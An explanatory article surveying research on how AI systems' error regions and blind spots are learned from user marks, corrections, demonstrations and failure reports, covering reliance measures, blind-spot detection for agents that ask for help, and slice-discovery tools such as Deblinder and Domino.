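# Learning where AI systems fail from user feedback, and what it shows about how people understand AI

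## Error regions, mental models and reliance

An AI system that is accurate overall can still be wrong most of the time on certain kinds of input. Researchers in machine learning and human–computer interaction look for these kinds of input, often with users' help. Users mark outputs as wrong, correct them, or describe where the system fails, and a second model can learn from this feedback. The feedback also shows where users believe the system fails, which often differs from where it actually fails.

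In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine software that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of leaving hospital. A doctor uses the prediction to decide whether to place the patient in a special, costly outpatient programme. The software makes mistakes on older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. If it does well on everyone else, its overall accuracy may still look respectable, and a doctor who knows only that figure has no reason to question its prediction for a 30-year-old with low blood pressure. A doctor who knows about the two groups can disregard the predictions for them and accept the rest.

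### Error regions and error boundaries

Each of the two groups is an *error region*, a set of inputs that can be described by shared features and on which an AI system is wrong more often than elsewhere. The system may still be right on some of these inputs.

The *error boundary* is the exact division between right and wrong outputs. Write *x* for an input and *h(x)* for the system's output on it. Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary as a function

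*f(x, h(x)) → {true, false}*

which is true where the output is correct and false where it is not. In the hospital example *f* is false for patients who are old with high blood pressure or young with low blood pressure, and true for all others. It should not be confused with the decision boundary, which separates the patients whom the software expects back from those it does not. Error boundaries vary in how short a description they allow and in how cleanly that description separates errors from successes, and both properties affect how easily people learn them.

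*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can learn to recognize, from random errors, which have no pattern to learn. If all of a system's errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it does better than the person on average, and never follow it if it does worse. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors are systematic.

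Researchers can describe an error region in patient records using columns such as age and blood pressure, but photographs and sentences have no such columns. Researchers therefore often convert each text or image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar items lie close together. A clustering algorithm then groups neighbouring items, and the researchers check which groups contain the most errors relative to their size. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes methods of this kind for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In these methods, another language model writes a description of what the items in a group have in common. However, items with similar embeddings may not share the feature that causes the errors. Two arithmetic problems may have similar embeddings because both are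 about apples, even though only one requires long division.

The doctor in the example cannot look up *f*. What the doctor has is a *mental model*, a person's beliefs about a system, and in particular about when it is right and wrong. Bansal and colleagues write its simplest form as

*m(x′) → {true, false}*

where *x′* stands for what the person can see. That is often different from what the system receives. A doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record omits, while the software may have fresher test results than the doctor has read. Two patients who look identical to the doctor can then differ for the software, and no rule stated in terms of *x′* will sort its errors perfectly. The best the doctor can hold is an *error map*, an estimate of how likely the system is to err on each kind of input. A machine can learn an error map too, and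 much of the research on user feedback compares the two.

Researchers also use "mental model" more loosely. In a workshop proposal, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) note that studies elicit people's mental models through interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and drawings, and that each method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is. One of their examples is a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and who may therefore send sensitive data to an outside company. That belief is about what the system can access, but the belief that matters most for reliance is a narrower one about which inputs the system handles correctly. Prediction tests come closest to measuring this narrower belief, because they ask people to predict whether the system will succeed.

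### What users' marks reveal

Feedback on errors can help developers warn users or repair the system, and it can help researchers learn what users believe. Developers can train a model on users' error marks to predict where the system is likely to err, then route those cases to a person or collect more training data of that kind. This works only if the marks are mostly right. Researchers studying users' beliefs don't need accurate marks, because a mistaken mark is as informative to them as a correct one.

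Deciding what to teach users requires knowing both where the AI fails and what users believe about it. Stringham and colleagues describe lessons that assume the worst case, in which users would otherwise use the AI on every input where it tends to fail. Feedback can replace that assumption with evidence. Users who already avoid using the AI in an error region need no lesson about that region, but those who avoid using it where it does well need to be taught that they can rely on it there.

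Whether a mark is evidence about the AI or about the user depends on whether the output was in fact wrong.

| | The AI is wrong | The AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| **User marks an error** | Correct mark: evidence of where the AI errs | False alarm: evidence that the user expects or sees errors where there are none |
| **User marks no error** | Miss: evidence that the user does not recognize this kind of error | Correct pass: no sign of a problem with either |

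The labels resemble those of signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) mentions the theory as one way to study how people detect AI errors. Correct marks are mainly evidence about the AI, while misses and false alarms are evidence about the user. The bottom row needs some caution because a user who marks nothing may have judged the output correct or may not have checked it.

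User marks do not separate wrong outputs from right ones that users marked by mistake, and this limits what a model can learn from them. Let *e* be the share of outputs in a region that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong outputs that users mark, and *F* the share of right outputs that they mark. Users will mark a share *He + F(1 − e)* of all outputs in the region. Suppose the AI is wrong on 75% of the inputs in one region and on about 6% elsewhere, and that users mark half of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones. They will mark 40% of outputs inside the region and about 12% outside it. A model trained on these marks finds the region but underestimates its error rate.

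Now suppose the wrong answers inside the region look plausible, so users catch only a tenth of them. The share of marked outputs there drops to 10%, below the level elsewhere, and the worst region disappears from the learned map. The model has learned where users notice errors, which can differ from where errors occur. Only an independent check, such as an answer key or an expert's verdict on a sample of cases, can distinguish the two.

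### Measuring reliance

Beliefs about errors affect decisions through reliance, which is different from trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something else, and reliance as doing what an adviser recommends. A person can rely on an adviser without trusting them, as in Schemmer and colleagues' example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice after concluding that it is the best option.

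*Over-reliance* means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines both terms similarly. *Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the AI's help.

Over-reliance is harder to count than to define. A common convention scores a wrong final decision that agrees with the AI as over-reliance, even when the person had reached the same wrong answer independently. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases. In their procedure, the person answers, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise. They count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that ten used each convention. Twenty of the 22 collected a first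 answer before showing the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first answer, and that people may cling to a first guess.

The main measures now in use are these:

| Measure | Cases counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | The person changes to the AI's answer | All cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's |
| Over-reliance rate | The person changes to the AI's answer | Cases of initial disagreement where the AI was wrong |
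| Under-reliance rate | The person does not change to the AI's answer | Cases of initial disagreement where the AI was right |
| Relative AI reliance | The person ends with the right answer | Cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right |
| Relative self-reliance | The person ends with the right answer | Cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong |
| Team accuracy | The final decision is correct | All cases |

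The over- and under-reliance rates follow *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), and the two relative measures come from Schemmer and colleagues. When a question has only two possible answers, relative self-reliance is one minus the over-reliance rate, and relative AI reliance is one minus the under-reliance rate.

Figures from different studies are not always comparable, even when the measures have the same name. Raees and Papangelis divide over-reliance by all initial disagreements between the person and the AI, including those where the AI was right. Suppose a person initially disagrees with the AI on 40 two-option questions, the AI is wrong on 10 of them, and the person switches to the AI's answer on 5 of those 10. The over-reliance rate is 50% (5 of 10) by Srinivasan and Thomason's definition and 12.5% (5 of 40) by Raees and Papangelis's.

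Team accuracy has the opposite weakness, because very different behaviour can produce the same number. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten two-option decisions in which the AI is right seven times and the person accepts seven of its recommendations. The final score can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which seven the person accepts. How much people rely on an AI is therefore separate from how well they choose when to rely on it, and a study that reports only one of these doesn't establish the other.

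These measures all suit a system that gives one answer that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that the measures fit conversations with language models poorly. A reply can be partly right, a user can adopt one paragraph and discard the next, and influence can build up over many exchanges. For personal and moral advice, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out, there may be no single correct answer, in which case the function *f* is undefined.

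Judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right is also difficult because nobody knows this at the time of the decision. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees both the person's answer and the AI's and picks whichever is more likely to be correct. In this sense, *calibrated reliance* means relying on the AI only where it is likely to do better than the alternative, so a person can meet the standard and still accept some wrong outputs.

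### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Of its 20 errors, 15 fall in a region of 20 questions, so it gets 5 of 20 right there and 75 of 80 right elsewhere. In Stringham and colleagues' terms, the region has a coverage of 75% (its share of all errors) and an error ratio of 3 (wrong answers divided by right ones). A person working alone gets 60% right both inside and outside the region. Overriding the AI means discarding its answer and giving one's own.

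| What the person does | Right in the region (of 20) | Right elsewhere (of 80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Overrides only in the region | 12 | 75 | 87 |
| Overrides in the region and on 30 typical other questions | 12 | about 65 | about 77 |
| Overrides on 20 typical questions outside the region only | 5 | about 68 | about 73 |

Inside the error region, the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 25%, so each override gains 0.35 of a point on average, and 20 overrides gain 7 points. Outside it, the AI is right about 94% of the time, and each override loses about a third of a point. About 21 overrides there cancel the gain, and 30 lose about 10 points, leaving the person worse off than someone who accepts every AI answer. A correct belief about where the AI fails can therefore do harm if it leads the person to distrust the AI elsewhere.

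The people in the last two rows of the table do badly for different reasons, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss and discrimination loss. (Guo and colleagues measure reliance only where the person and the AI disagree; the table counts all overridden questions to keep the arithmetic simple.) The person who overrides 50 questions includes all the right ones but overrides too often, which is reliance loss. Telling them how accurate the AI is overall might help. The person who overrides 20 questions outside the region overrides as often as the best scorer but on the wrong questions, which is discrimination loss, so they need to learn where the region is.

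Knowing the region also doesn't help unless the person can give better answers there than the AI. If the person is right on only 25% of the questions in the region, as they would be by guessing among four options, overriding the AI there yields 5 right answers, the same as the AI alone, and the total stays at 80. Accepting the AI's wrong answers in the region still counts as over-reliance under the ordinary definition, but on average it doesn't lower the total. With yes-or-no questions, the person can improve the total without any skill at the task, because reversing the AI's answer throughout the region gets 15 of the 20 right, for a total of 90.

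In the four-option case, a person's mental model could be correct and still not improve the team's measured accuracy. Stringham and colleagues therefore propose separately measuring how accurately a person can predict whether the AI will answer a given question correctly.

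## Learning an agent's blind spots from corrections and demonstrations

A self-driving car may learn to drive in a simulator that contains cars and trucks but no ambulances. On a real road, its software treats an ambulance like any other large white vehicle and drives on when it should pull over. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for such a system to learn from feedback where it is likely to make such mistakes, so that it can ask for help there. In reinforcement learning, an *agent* (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its *policy* is the rule it learns, which assigns an action to every situation.

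### The definition of a blind spot

The agent describes each situation using only the features it had in the simulator. Call this description a simulator state, *s_sim*, and the full situation on the road a real state, *s_real*. A road with an ambulance ahead and the same road with a white van ahead are two real states but one simulator state, so the policy *π_sim* picks the same action for both. A helper, whom the paper calls the *oracle*, sees the real state. The oracle judges actions with a function *A(s, a)*, which is 0 if action *a* is acceptable in state *s* and 1 if it is not. A simulator state is a *blind spot* if

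*A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one s_real that maps to s_sim*

A state is a blind spot if the agent acts wrongly in even one case of it. For example, if one white vehicle in twenty is an ambulance, the state still counts even though the agent acts correctly in it 95% of the time.

The method learns an error map, which gives the probability that each simulator state is a blind spot. It does not retrain the policy, because more training cannot solve the problem. The agent cannot tell the ambulance from the van, so it has to choose one action for both, even though they call for different ones. If it learns to pull over, it will stop for every white van. With an error map, it can instead pass the decision to someone who sees the difference. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, also point out that learning the correct policy can take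 much more data than learning where the current one fails.

### Two kinds of noise

The oracle labels real states, but the agent can only record each label under a simulator state, which may cover both harmless and dangerous real states. An "unacceptable" label on the agent's action proves that the simulator state is a blind spot, but an "acceptable" one proves little, because the oracle may have judged only the harmless version. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this *state-representation noise*. If the dangerous version appears in 5% of visits, the chance that 20 visits all miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 visits.

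*Action-mismatch noise* arises when the agent watches the oracle perform the task and gets no feedback on its own actions. The agent compares what the oracle did with what it would have done and records any difference as "unacceptable". But if the oracle slows down behind a truck where the agent would have changed lanes, both actions may be fine. The agent can therefore mistake safe states for dangerous ones, which is the opposite of the error caused by state-representation noise. Both kinds of noise occur even when the oracle makes no mistakes, and real users add misses and false alarms.

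### Five kinds of feedback

The paper compares five ways of collecting labels. All five have state-representation noise.

| Feedback | Who determines which states get labels | How the agent gets a label | Action-mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The agent, by acting while the oracle watches | The oracle interrupts an unacceptable action; silence counts as acceptance | No |
| Demonstrations | The oracle, by performing the task | The agent compares the oracle's action with its own choice | Yes |
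| Reviewed demonstrations | The oracle, by performing the task | As above, but the oracle then judges each action that differed | No |
| Random states with verdicts | Chance | The oracle judges the agent's action | No |
| Random states with comparison | Chance | The agent compares the oracle's action with its own choice | Yes |

People would not naturally give feedback on randomly chosen states. The two random conditions are a benchmark for measuring how much accuracy the other three lose by using labels only from states along someone's route.

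### From labels to requests for help

The agent first has to combine the conflicting labels for each state it has visited. The authors use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating how often observers err when nobody knows the right answers. It estimates three things together: the share of states that are blind spots (*α*), how often blind spots and safe states receive an "unacceptable" label (*u_b* and *u_s*), and the probability that each visited state is a blind spot. For a state with *k* "unacceptable" labels out of *n*, that probability is

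*P = αL_b / (αL_b + (1 − α)L_s)*, where *L_b = u_b^k (1 − u_b)^(n−k)* and *L_s = u_s^k (1 − u_s)^(n−k)*

Each estimate depends on the others, so *expectation maximization* alternates between them. It starts from the share of "unacceptable" labels in each state, uses these shares to estimate *α*, *u_b* and *u_s*, recomputes the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats until the values converge.

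When the feedback has no action-mismatch noise, safe states never receive an "unacceptable" label, so *u_s* is fixed at zero. A single "unacceptable" label therefore raises *P* to 1, while "acceptable" labels lower it only gradually. If 10% of states are blind spots and 5% of the labels in a blind spot are "unacceptable", a state whose 20 labels are all "acceptable" still has a 3.8% chance of being a blind spot.

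Aggregation covers only the states that received labels. To predict blind spots in other states, the method trains a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, and gives more weight to states whose labels are more certain. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could be right almost always by calling every state safe. *Oversampling* prevents this by repeating the blind-spot examples until the two classes are equally common.

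Oversampling makes the classifier overestimate how common blind spots are, so a *calibration* step follows. This step uses a held-back 30% of the data to choose a probability threshold at which the share of held-back states flagged by the classifier matches the estimated share of blind spots in the training data. When the agent later acts in the real environment, it asks the oracle what to do in every state above the threshold and follows its own policy elsewhere. Where accidents are much worse than extra questions, a designer can lower the threshold so that the agent asks more often.

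### Results in two games

The feedback in these experiments came from a simulated oracle, not from people. The oracle was a second agent, trained with access to every feature, whose estimates of long-run reward were used to judge the first agent's actions. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the worst mistakes.

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The "real" version adds bad fruit on the right side of the screen, with a penalty of 100 for being directly underneath it. The agent cannot see which fruit is bad. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes and earns a small reward for flying high. The "real" version includes copper pipes, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high around them. It cannot see what a pipe is made of.

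The Catcher results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1. "Seen" states received labels, and "unseen" states did not.

| Feedback in Catcher | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states with verdicts | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
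| Random states with comparison | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |

With random states, the method finds nearly all blind spots under the strict oracle, even with action-mismatch noise. Scores fall by about half when the labels come from states visited while playing the game, so the choice of states matters more here than the noise in the labels. A skilled player keeps away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain almost no states close to it, which are the states the untaught agent heads for. Corrections follow the agent's own route until the oracle steps in, which explains why they score higher than demonstrations under the lenient oracle.

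A map can score poorly and still prevent accidents, so in another test the agent plays FlappyBird with the learned map and can ask for help.

| Agent in FlappyBird | Strict: reward | Strict: asks | Lenient: reward | Lenient: asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Learned from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
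| Learned from demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

Under the lenient oracle, the agent that learned from corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. It still lost far more than an agent that always asked.

Under the lenient oracle, reviewing the demonstrations removed false alarms, but the agent then did worse than if it had never asked the oracle at all. Before the review, the agent asked wherever its choice differed from the demonstrator's, including at the start of the approach to a pipe, and the oracle's answers steered it onto a safe path. The review correctly marked these early states as safe, so the agent stopped asking, flew high and reached dangerous states that no demonstration had covered.

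Corrections also leave a gap. The oracle stops the agent before it reaches the most dangerous states, so those states are never labeled, and an agent that starts a game in one will not ask for help. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a longer journal article by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), estimates which states follow from which actions and copies each "unacceptable" label a few steps forward, to the states the agent would have reached. In the game Catcher, this brought the agent's reward close to that of an agent that had collected its labels without being stopped, and collecting labels that way would be unsafe outside a game.

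The same article tests a less skilled demonstrator, who picks any acceptable action at random. In Catcher, the accuracy of the aggregated labels rose from 48% to 93%, because the labels in safe states became more alike and easier to tell from those in blind spots. But the agent's reward fell from about 45 to about −10, because the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were and set the threshold too high. As a result, the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%.

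### When no visible feature gives the danger away

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can see. The agent can't recognise ambulances, but it can see a vehicle's size and colour. Suppose one vehicle in twenty is an ambulance, all ambulances are large and white, and 10% of all vehicles are large and white. An agent that asks for help at every large white vehicle would ask at 10% of vehicles and miss no ambulances. If ambulances instead had the same mix of sizes and colours as other traffic, an agent that asked at 10% of vehicles would catch only 10% of ambulances, however it chose them. Every simulator state would have the same risk, so the map would not help the agent decide when to ask.

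Most real cases lie between these extremes. In an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues' 2019 paper, a noisy feature picks out 30% of ambulances, so the agent can learn to hand over control for those but not for the rest. On real robots, *UniIntervene* (2026) tests an earlier type of system, in which an image classifier predicts failures from two camera views and recent estimates of how well the task is going. Where failures were visually subtle, the classifier did poorly at predicting when the robot needed intervention, with F1 scores of 0.33 for inserting a computer memory module and 0.25 for folding a towel. The researchers set up this classifier as a comparison for their own method, so a better-tuned version might score higher.

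An agent's own uncertainty can't replace outside feedback for finding its blind spots. ThriftyDAgger, a system described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), requests help when several versions of its policy disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar state, or when a learned estimate of the risk of failure is high. Ten people played a memory card game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. Both the people and the robots did better at their tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with the next-best methods. But disagreement works as a warning only if the agent can distinguish the unfamiliar situation from familiar ones. If none of the policies can detect ambulances, for example, they will all treat a road with an ambulance on it as normal.

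### Helpers with blind spots of their own

The 2018 experiments assume a human helper who knows the right action everywhere, but the 2019 paper does not. In its driving example, the agent handles cars and trucks well but has never encountered an ambulance, while the human recognizes ambulances but drives poorly near trucks. The agent's sensors can now detect many features, but the agent has learned to ignore those that did not matter in the simulator.

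The method first looks for features that the human uses and the agent ignores. It fits a model that predicts the human's actions in the demonstrations, then removes each feature the model doesn't need. This selection step matters because many differences between a simulator and the world are irrelevant. In one test, trees were green in the simulator and red outside it. Without the selection step, the system treated red trees as a sign of the agent's blind spots and always gave the human control.

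The system next attributes disagreements to either the agent or the human. If the two would act differently in a demonstration state, the system labels the state a blind spot for the agent when one of the newly found features is present, and otherwise attributes the difference to human error. The method assumes that the agent acts optimally in simulator states, so it labels a simulator state a blind spot for the human if the human's predicted action is much worse than the agent's. Two classifiers then estimate *p_a* and *p_h*, the probabilities that a state is a blind spot for the agent and for the human. The agent acts if *p_a ≤ p_h*, and otherwise the human does.

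This rule automates calibrated reliance. In a variant of Catcher and in three-lane highway driving, the team earned much more reward than the agent or the human alone, and almost as much as with the best possible hand-offs. The "human" was again a program, trained on a restricted version of the task. The method also does not handle situations where both partners have a blind spot, because handing over control cannot prevent the error.

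### Inferring what a person cannot see

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents the Generative Error Model, which lets an observer who knows the true situation and the right actions work out what another person or program cannot see. The model separates these blind spots from *execution noise*, which covers errors such as slips and memory lapses that occur even when the person sees the situation correctly. The two need different remedies, since better training does little for a driver who cannot see the car beside them.

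The model describes how an error comes about in four steps:

1. A list *b* records, for each feature of the situation, whether the person can see it.
2. The person observes the true situation minus the features they cannot see.
3. The person fills the gaps with assumptions and arrives at an assumed situation, *s*.
4. With probability 1 − *η* the person takes the best action for *s*, and with probability *η* a random one.

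The observer sees the true situations and the person's actions *a_i*, and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

*P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) P(η) ∏_i Σ_s P(s | o_i) π\*(a_i | s, η)*

Here *o_i* is what someone with blind spots *b* would observe in case *i*, and *π\** gives the probability of each action in step 4. A list *b* becomes more probable if it makes the person's errors look like sensible choices in the situation they assumed.

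The first test of the model used a colour-blind program that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a 10-by-10 grid. After 100 observed actions, the model gave 70% probability to the correct answer, that the program could see where an object was but not its colour. It was much worse at estimating noise, which it put at 40% when the true figure was 10%. Leaving noise out made the results worse, because the model then treated random slips as extra blind spots.

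In the second test, human participants had two minutes to memorize a menu of three dishes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen with 14 ingredients. The researchers had deliberately left the salt and sugar unlabelled. About 24% of all actions were errors. Mix-ups of salt and sugar accounted for 7 percentage points and other mistakes for 17. The model had to identify exactly which ingredient locations a participant could not tell apart, out of about 470 possible combinations. It succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. It also inferred that participants most likely took the salt for sugar.

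People's errors can thus reveal a false belief that nobody asked them about. But the observer needs to know the right answer in every case, and the same errors can have more than one explanation. For example, a careful person with one blind spot may behave much like a careless person with none.

### What real interventions look like

The 2020 article left tests with real users to future work and predicted that they would involve delayed corrections and smaller samples. Studies from 2026 show that people also differ from the simulated oracle in when and why they intervene. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. The simulated oracle interrupts as soon as an action is bad enough. People instead intervened when the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps, and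 the quality of its current action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened.

If people react to a stall, they may step in at a different state from the one where the robot went wrong, so a method that labels only the moment of intervention may put the blind spot in the wrong place. The corrections were also imperfect. At the states where people took over, the robot's final policy preferred other actions, with values at least as high as those of the human's actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute much of this action-mismatch noise to tasks with several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right.

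They then built a simulated human whose probability of intervening depends on whether recent progress has fallen below a threshold. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with this simulated human as with real people. The older model, which reacts to single bad actions, matched the real order less well. Conclusions from the 2018 oracle about which kind of feedback works best may therefore not apply to human supervisors.

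Developers already train on such interventions at scale. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have two people supervise twelve robots. They label the camera view "help needed" at the moment an operator orders a takeover, and "no help needed" during normal running. A vision-language model learns from these examples to call for a takeover by itself. The labels resemble the corrections of 2018, and they too treat the absence of an intervention as acceptance. Robots trained with the whole system succeeded in 80–95% of attempts on four tasks, but that figure does not measure how well the takeover predictor works on its own.

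When people differ in how closely they supervise an agent, the absence of a correction is weak evidence that the agent did well. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with an AI agent that operates websites. One group almost never intervened. Others intervened often, stepped in briefly and handed control back, or took over late and finished the task themselves. Not all interventions marked errors, either. Some people stepped in because they had only just realized what they wanted, such as a particular brand of toothpaste, and some took over to prevent a mistake before it happened. A takeover also comes without a stated reason, unlike the written failure reports that other researchers collect.

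These differences make interventions hard to predict. A language model trained on the recordings predicted them with an F1 score of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for always predicting an intervention. A weak signal also limits what an agent can learn from interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) finds that agents trained only to avoid interventions do well when interventions are informative and worse as they become less informative, because many different policies may lead to equally few interventions.

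Even so, imperfect predictions can make an agent more pleasant to work with. When the web agent asked for input only where its model expected an intervention, 16 people rated it on questions about effort, control and speed. Their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than users' ratings of the earlier version, but they do not measure whether the agent asked at the points where it would have erred. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that learns from past missions to request help when it cannot make progress alone and a human is likely to improve the outcome. In simulation and in a study with physical robots, this improved task performance and reduced the operators' workload.

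## Finding an image model's failures from user reports and clustered errors

When a supervisor takes over from a robot, developers learn roughly where something went wrong but have to guess why. Users can also describe failures in words, and a few hundred descriptions together may point to a common cause. Without user reports, an algorithm can sort a model's errors into groups of similar images, and a person then works out what each group has in common. Developers use both methods to look for a *failure pattern*, a description in words of what the examples in an error region share, such as "stop signs partly covered by snow".

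### Asking users what went wrong

Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, propose that developers collect *failure reports*, short texts in which users describe how or why an AI system failed. In their example, travellers at passport control must take off their glasses for a photograph, and software checks that they have. If the software makes a mistake, the traveller could type a sentence about it at the kiosk.

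The most useful question to ask users about an error depends on the task. A photo caption can be wrong in many ways, so developers learn most by asking *how* it is wrong. A user might write that the dog is holding a frisbee, not a tennis ball. An eyeglass detector only answers yes or no, so the mistake is obvious and it is more useful to ask *why* it happened. A user might blame thin frames or a person looking to the side. This is a guess, because the user sees the image and the wrong output but not how the model reached it. The answer directly shows what the user thinks confuses the model, but it is only indirect evidence of what actually does.

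The researchers trained an eyeglass detector on photographs of celebrities, and it was right more than 99% of the time. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each worker three images on which a model had failed. The task took about five minutes and paid $1. The workers produced 163 "why" reports on the eyeglass detector and 55 "how" reports on a captioning model.

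Every image in the task was a known failure, so the workers could not miss an error or report one that wasn't there. Users of a finished product would have to notice failures themselves, but their reports could reveal problems that don't appear in the developers' test images.

### From reports to tested hypotheses

Nobody wants to read thousands of reports one by one, so Cabrera and colleagues built a tool called Deblinder to organize them. It works in four steps:

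1. An algorithm extracts key phrases from the reports.
2. Deblinder converts each phrase into an embedding of 300 numbers.
3. It flattens the embeddings into a two-dimensional map, on which phrases with similar meanings lie close together and frequent ones appear larger. "Frames" and "rims" are neighbours, while "hat" and "helmet" sit together elsewhere.
4. A developer opens a phrase, reads the reports behind it, and collects those that seem to share a cause under a named hypothesis.

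The reports cannot confirm the hypothesis. They include only failures, so they give no error rate. If 20 reports mention clear frames and the detector has processed images of 2,000 people wearing them, it failed on 1% of those people, which may be no worse than its usual rate. The stated cause may also be wrong. Perhaps the people with clear frames were all wearing their glasses low on the nose, and the position caused the errors.

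Deblinder offers a test for each problem. Developers can search the web for new photographs that fit the hypothesis and see how often the model fails on them. They can also edit an image, for example by darkening the clear frames, and check whether the output changes. The edit leaves the glasses in the same position, so a changed output would suggest that the clear frames caused the failure.

Eight doctoral students and two software developers, all with at least three years' experience in machine learning, tried Deblinder on the eyeglass reports. Seven suspected that thin, clear or missing rims caused the errors, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. Two suspected poor image quality, and two suspected that people were looking sideways. One person each suspected eyebrows that resemble frames, shadows over the eyes, and oddly positioned glasses. The overlap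 shows that Deblinder brings out the common themes in a set of reports, but it is weak evidence about the detector because all ten participants read the same reports. One participant did not realize at first that every report concerned an error, which would make it hard to see why further tests were needed.

The published results report how many people proposed each hypothesis, but not how many hypotheses survived testing. A retraining experiment comes closest to confirming them. The researchers collected 673 new images of clear glasses and covered faces, based on the most common hypotheses, and added them to the training data. At almost every size of training set, the detector scored higher than one trained with 644 ordinary new images of people with and without glasses, though the advantage shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the practitioners had found real gaps in the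 data, but the experiment cannot confirm any single hypothesis because it mixed several kinds of image.

Failure reports also require inputs that people can judge. Participants thought the method would suit photographs and captions, or X-rays if radiologists wrote the reports, but not financial data, where few people can spot a wrong output.

### Grouping the errors first

Developers who have a test set with correct labels know which images the model got wrong. *Slice discovery* methods search such a set for slices, groups of examples on which the model performs unusually badly. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain. Hospital data may not record who has a drain, in which case developers can't look up the error rate for patients without one.

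*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) finds slices in three steps. First, it turns each image into an embedding with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so a photograph of a race car lies close to the words "race car".

Next, Domino clusters the images by content and error together. Write *z* for an image's embedding, *y* for its correct label and *ŷ* for the model's prediction. The score for how well the image fits cluster *j* is

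*P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ*

The number *γ* sets how much weight the label and prediction get relative to the content. Suppose the classifier has missed a photograph of a car, and two equally large clusters contain only cars. The classifier recognizes 80% of the cars in cluster A and 20% of those in cluster B. The miss then favours B by a factor of (0.8/0.2)^γ, or 4^γ. With *γ* = 1 the factor is 4. With *γ* = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues use, it is about a million, so the photograph joins B unless its content fits A a million times better. Ratios that large are possible because the embeddings have many dimensions and small differences multiply. When *γ* is low, the images in a group look more alike, but few of them may be errors. Raising it concentrates the errors in some groups, though the images in those groups may have little in common.

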